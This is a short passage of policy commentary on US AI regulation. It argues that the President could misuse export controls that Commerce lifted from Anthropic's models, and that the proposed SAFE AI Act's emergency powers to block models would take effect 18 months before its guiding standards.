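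Even without a new law, the President could misuse existing export controls. When the Commerce Department lifted them from Anthropic's models, it reserved the right to reconsider. A statute could reduce the risk of misuse if it replaced that improvised power with one that required evidence and allowed a quick appeal, but it would increase the risk if it only added another power to block models. The SAFE AI Act's timetable is a concern because the Secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately, while most of the other measures would start 18 months later. In the meantime, officials could stop a model without the standards meant to guide them.
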